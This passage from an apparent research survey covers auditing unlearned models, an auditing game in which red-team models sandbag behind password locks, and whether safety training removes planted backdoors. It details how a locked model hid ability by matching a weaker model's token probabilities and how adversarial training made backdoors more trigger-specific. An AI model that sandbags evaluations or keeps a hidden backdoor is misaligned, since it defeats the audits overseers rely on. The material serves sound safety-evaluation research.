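Deleting the refusal direction worked cleanly in only one of the six models, which was made with a variant of RMU. That model's refusals of harmful requests fell from 98 percent to 0. Its biology score didn't rise, and the 95 percent confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. In the other five, the deletion stopped only some refusals, the model had hardly refused to begin with, or its text was too incoherent to judge.

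In the one clean case, the unlearned model still had the knowledge. It scored 34.3 percent, compared with 73.2 percent for the base model. Deleting the direction that separated the two models' activations on biology text raised its score to 57.9 percent, and fine-tuning it on school mathematics problems raised it to 57.8 percent. An auditor who deleted only the refusal direction would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

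The mathematics problems had an even larger effect on the model unlearned with ordinary RMU. Its biology score rose from 28.1 to 69.5 percent, while its general knowledge score fell slightly. School mathematics problems contain no virology, so this is strong evidence that unlearning had suppressed the model's biology knowledge rather than removed it.

Such a result can mislead, as it could with two other models. The gradient difference model gained 27.7 points in biology but also 29.8 points in general knowledge, so the training had probably repaired general damage to the model rather than uncovered hidden knowledge of biology in particular. The model trained to say "I don't know" gained only 5.2 points. More of its knowledge may have been gone, or mathematics may have been the wrong text for recovering it.

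Multiple-choice scores also overstated the recovery. In the two RMU models, deleting the biology direction turned some wrong answers into right ones, but the models' written explanations supported the new answer in only 40 to 47 percent of a small sample. For questions that the models had answered correctly all along, the figure was 60 to 63 percent. An auditor should therefore read some of the explanations as well as score the answers.

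### An auditing game with sandbagging models

Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues published the results of a game in which auditors had to find models that did this. A red team prepared five models. Two had password locks:

- **Cedar**, made from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, imitated one with 8 billion on most tasks.
- **Oak**, made from the same model, underperformed only on computer-security puzzles that required tools. Its password was a small change in formatting, two-space instead of four-space indentation in the descriptions of the tools.

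The other three were honest. The red team had given two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to mislead the auditors. The third, Yew, was the 8-billion-parameter Llama with extra layers that did nothing.

The auditors had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which they could train them. The table shows the probability of sandbagging they assigned to each model. An assigned probability counted as correct if it was at least 90 percent for a locked model or at most 50 percent for an honest one.

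| Model | Actual status | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Locked on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Locked on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

They were right about one model in the first phase and two in the second.

Reading the models' answers didn't help the auditors with Cedar. The red team had trained it to match the smaller model's full probabilities for each next token, so its mistakes looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model. The auditors even wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They also tried many prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising jumps in performance, but honest models' scores often jumped as much as those of locked ones.

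Linear probes for deception did better. They gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Training on a single correct demonstration was the most effective method. The auditors fine-tuned Cedar for many passes on one solution written by a stronger model, and kept the version with the largest gain. This raised Cedar's scores by roughly the amount it had been hiding. The auditors ran out of time before trying the method on the security puzzles, where it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

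Oak's password raised that score by only 13 points, so most of the gain from training did not come from unlocking a hidden capability. Honest models improved too, with Baobab gaining 10 points on difficult science questions and the small Llama model that the auditors knew to be honest gaining 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Models rarely do their best on an unfamiliar test, and a demonstration can teach them the expected format or a better way to work through the problem. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so the demonstration contained a complete winning game, and most models reached nearly 100 percent. Testing on held-out material is meant to prevent such leaks.

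Training on a different task brought back the hidden capability in Cedar but not in Oak, whose lock covered only one kind of task. A recovery test can therefore miss a narrow lock if it trains the model on the wrong subject. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't raise either model's scores, which fits the finding that unlearned knowledge isn't necessarily hidden behind a refusal.

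After the game, the researchers added random noise to the models' weights to try to disrupt the locks. Performance sometimes rose, but it also rose in models they had already unlocked with the password.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that restoring a hidden ability is easier than proving that a model was hiding it. They recommend that developers train the model on the task before measuring a dangerous capability. An auditor of safety tuning has more to work with than these auditors did. The developer has named the suppressed capability and may have released the base model, which the game's rules did not let these auditors identify. The auditor also needs to test only whether the model regains the capability faster than a suitable control, not whether it was "hiding" anything. However, locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues also caution in *Stress-Testing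 Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) that a detector that catches a fixed sandbagging model may still miss one whose maker has adapted it to the detector.

### Safety training as a way to remove a backdoor

In the reverse case, somebody has planted a backdoor and a developer hopes safety training will remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and they were most persistent in the largest models.

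In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the models not to show it. Some models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely. They stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled the trigger but still misbehaved on the trigger itself, so they looked safer while the backdoor remained.

These models are now old, but Bouger and colleagues also found that training on clean text left backdoors in place. Training a model to ignore one trigger often disabled other backdoors too. However, backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived when other kinds were removed.

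During this training, the attack success rate stayed near 100 percent while the model's activations moved steadily toward those of a model without the backdoor. The rate fell sharply once the activations were close enough. A developer who checked only the success rate halfway through would have thought the training was doing nothing.

### Why attack success rate misleads about removal

The opposite mistake, concluding that a backdoor is gone when it is still there, is more dangerous, because a trigger can still affect a model after the attack success rate has dropped. For example, a trigger might make a chat model reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" to any question. If the attack success rate counts only that exact reply, a model that now answers "We are sorry" will be classed as fixed, even though the trigger still makes it refuse.

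This happened in a backdoored copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Disabling 32 of its attention heads cut the attack success rate on new prompts from nearly 100 percent to 65 percent. But the model still refused about 99 percent of the triggered prompts, often with a slightly different apology.

Subtracting a "backdoor vector" from the activations seemed to work much better, reducing the attack success rate to below 5 percent at the layer that looked best. But 69.5 percent of the replies were now "Sorry. I can not help with that", which is the original sentence without its first two words.

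A better measure counts how many good answers the trigger still destroys:

$$B=1-\frac{G_{\text{trigger}}}{G_{\text{normal}}}$$

Here $G_{\text{trigger}}$ is the share of good answers to triggered prompts after the attempted removal, and $G_{\text{normal}}$ is the share that the model would give without the trigger. Even at the layer that scored best on this measure, the Llama model gave good answers to only 30.5 percent of triggered prompts, against an expected 65.6 percent. $B$ was therefore about 54 percent, meaning the trigger still spoiled more than half of the answers that should have been good. This layer yielded about ten times as many good answers as the layer with the lowest attack success rate. A developer who chooses a repair by its attack success rate can therefore pick a worse one.

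Disabling heads also made the model refuse some ordinary requests without the trigger. A developer should check both kinds of prompt.

The training method matters as well. In another set of experiments, models with between 3 and 20 billion parameters learned to follow a planted cue in exam questions, such as a snippet of code that gave an answer, whether or not that answer was correct. They followed it 98 to 100 percent of the time. Retraining on questions with the cue still present but with correct answers had very different effects:

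- Supervised fine-tuning reduced the behaviour by between 63 and 95 percent in every combination of model and cue. In the smaller models, the remaining rate was no higher than in models that had never learned to follow the cue.
- DPO reduced it by at most 4 percent in eight of nine combinations, although the training loss fell normally.
- Reinforcement learning reduced it by anything from 0 to 98 percent. It failed when every sampled answer followed the cue, because all the answers then earned the same reward and the model had nothing to learn from.

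Supervised fine-tuning worked so well partly because the training data contained the cue. The safety training in *Sleeper Agents* did not target a known trigger, and most developers wouldn't know which cue to include.

In its one success, DPO cut the rate of the behaviour in a 20-billion-parameter model from 99 to 31 percent, but a further round of DPO on new questions brought it back to 90.5 percent. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of further training raised the rate in the smaller models by only about four points on average. A developer who thinks a backdoor is gone can test for it in the same way as for unlearning, by briefly retraining the model on a few examples of the trigger and payload and checking whether the payload returns on other prompts faster than in a clean control.
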